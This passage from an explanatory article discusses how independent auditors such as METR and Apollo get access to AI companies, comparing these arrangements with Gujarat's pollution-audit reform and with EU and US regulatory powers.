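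OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote about the scope of METR's work that these terms fall short of what METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

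Apollo Research secured the useful right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An auditor with this right can write "we asked for the bank statements and did not get them", and the regulator can then give a favourable report less weight.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides on publication |
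|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the auditor arrange visits | The auditor must submit the report to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | As before, with unannounced re-checks | As before |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic, with three agreed exclusions | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
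| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not announced | Anthropic, for a narrow topic | Anthropic must approve |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for a suitable evaluator: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. None of these conditions requires someone other than Anthropic to choose the evaluator.

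### Who can require an audit

All of these arrangements depend on the developers' consent. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors partly as a way of meeting this commitment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, study and publish.

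The European Commission can examine general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie most agents, without the provider's consent. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate Europe-wide risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

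An expert the Commission appoints is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's new system, because the provider does not choose the expert. But these powers concern the providers of models, so they would not let the Commission inspect a furniture buyer's spending cap.

In the United States, legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have taken up audits. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have encouraged AI developers to seek outside certification by giving those with a certificate from an approved private body a defence against some claims for injury or damage. The value of this incentive depends on how strict the certifiers are, since a lenient one would attract customers, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

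Governments can also investigate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into the large AI companies. In California's lawsuit, a court could order OpenAI to disclose documents that it would not have shown to an invited outsider.

### Capture, secrecy, cost and competence

Critics doubt that outside auditors will remain independent even under good rules. Anthropic, for example, named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

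Non-profit evaluators avoid this conflict but still depend on the companies for access, so one that publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. Employees can also come under pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals may speak less freely in an interview, especially if their employer knows who took part.

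The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the best protection is to have someone other than the company appoint the auditor. The European Commission can already appoint experts itself.

Companies reasonably object that auditors could leak secrets. Reuters reports that information a laboratory regards as vital intellectual property can also bear on how dangerous a model is. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as approved devices and limits on which models' records each researcher can see.

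Secrecy is a better reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out. The purchasing company could let its auditor see every price in a locked room but publish only the number of orders above the cap. Deciding who has to justify a redaction is harder. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators such as METR currently have to explain in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is relevant. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly reverses this, because the two sides agreed beforehand which redactions were allowed.

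Whether audits are worth their cost depends on what a failure would cost. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. A small company that buys office furniture could not justify a team of six for four months, but it could afford to have someone compare its payments with its cap once a year. At the largest AI developers, the source of the money is a bigger obstacle than the amount. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which keeps it independent of the companies but makes it dependent on donors. A levy on developers, distributed by the regulator, would be closer to the central fund in Gujarat.

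There may also be too few competent people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because reading its internal documents alone would take most of their time. He compares them unfavourably with the resident examiners regulators place in large banks, an analogy Anthropic had used. Krell sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point about the volume of material.

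Six people can do useful work if they make claims only about what they examined. For instance, they could test one monitoring system thoroughly and say nothing about the rest of the company. They will probably have to keep using AI agents to read records, and a version of the re-checks in Gujarat could make the results more reliable. People who had not seen the agents' conclusions would analyse a random fifth of the same records, and the investigators would publish how often these people and the agents disagreed.
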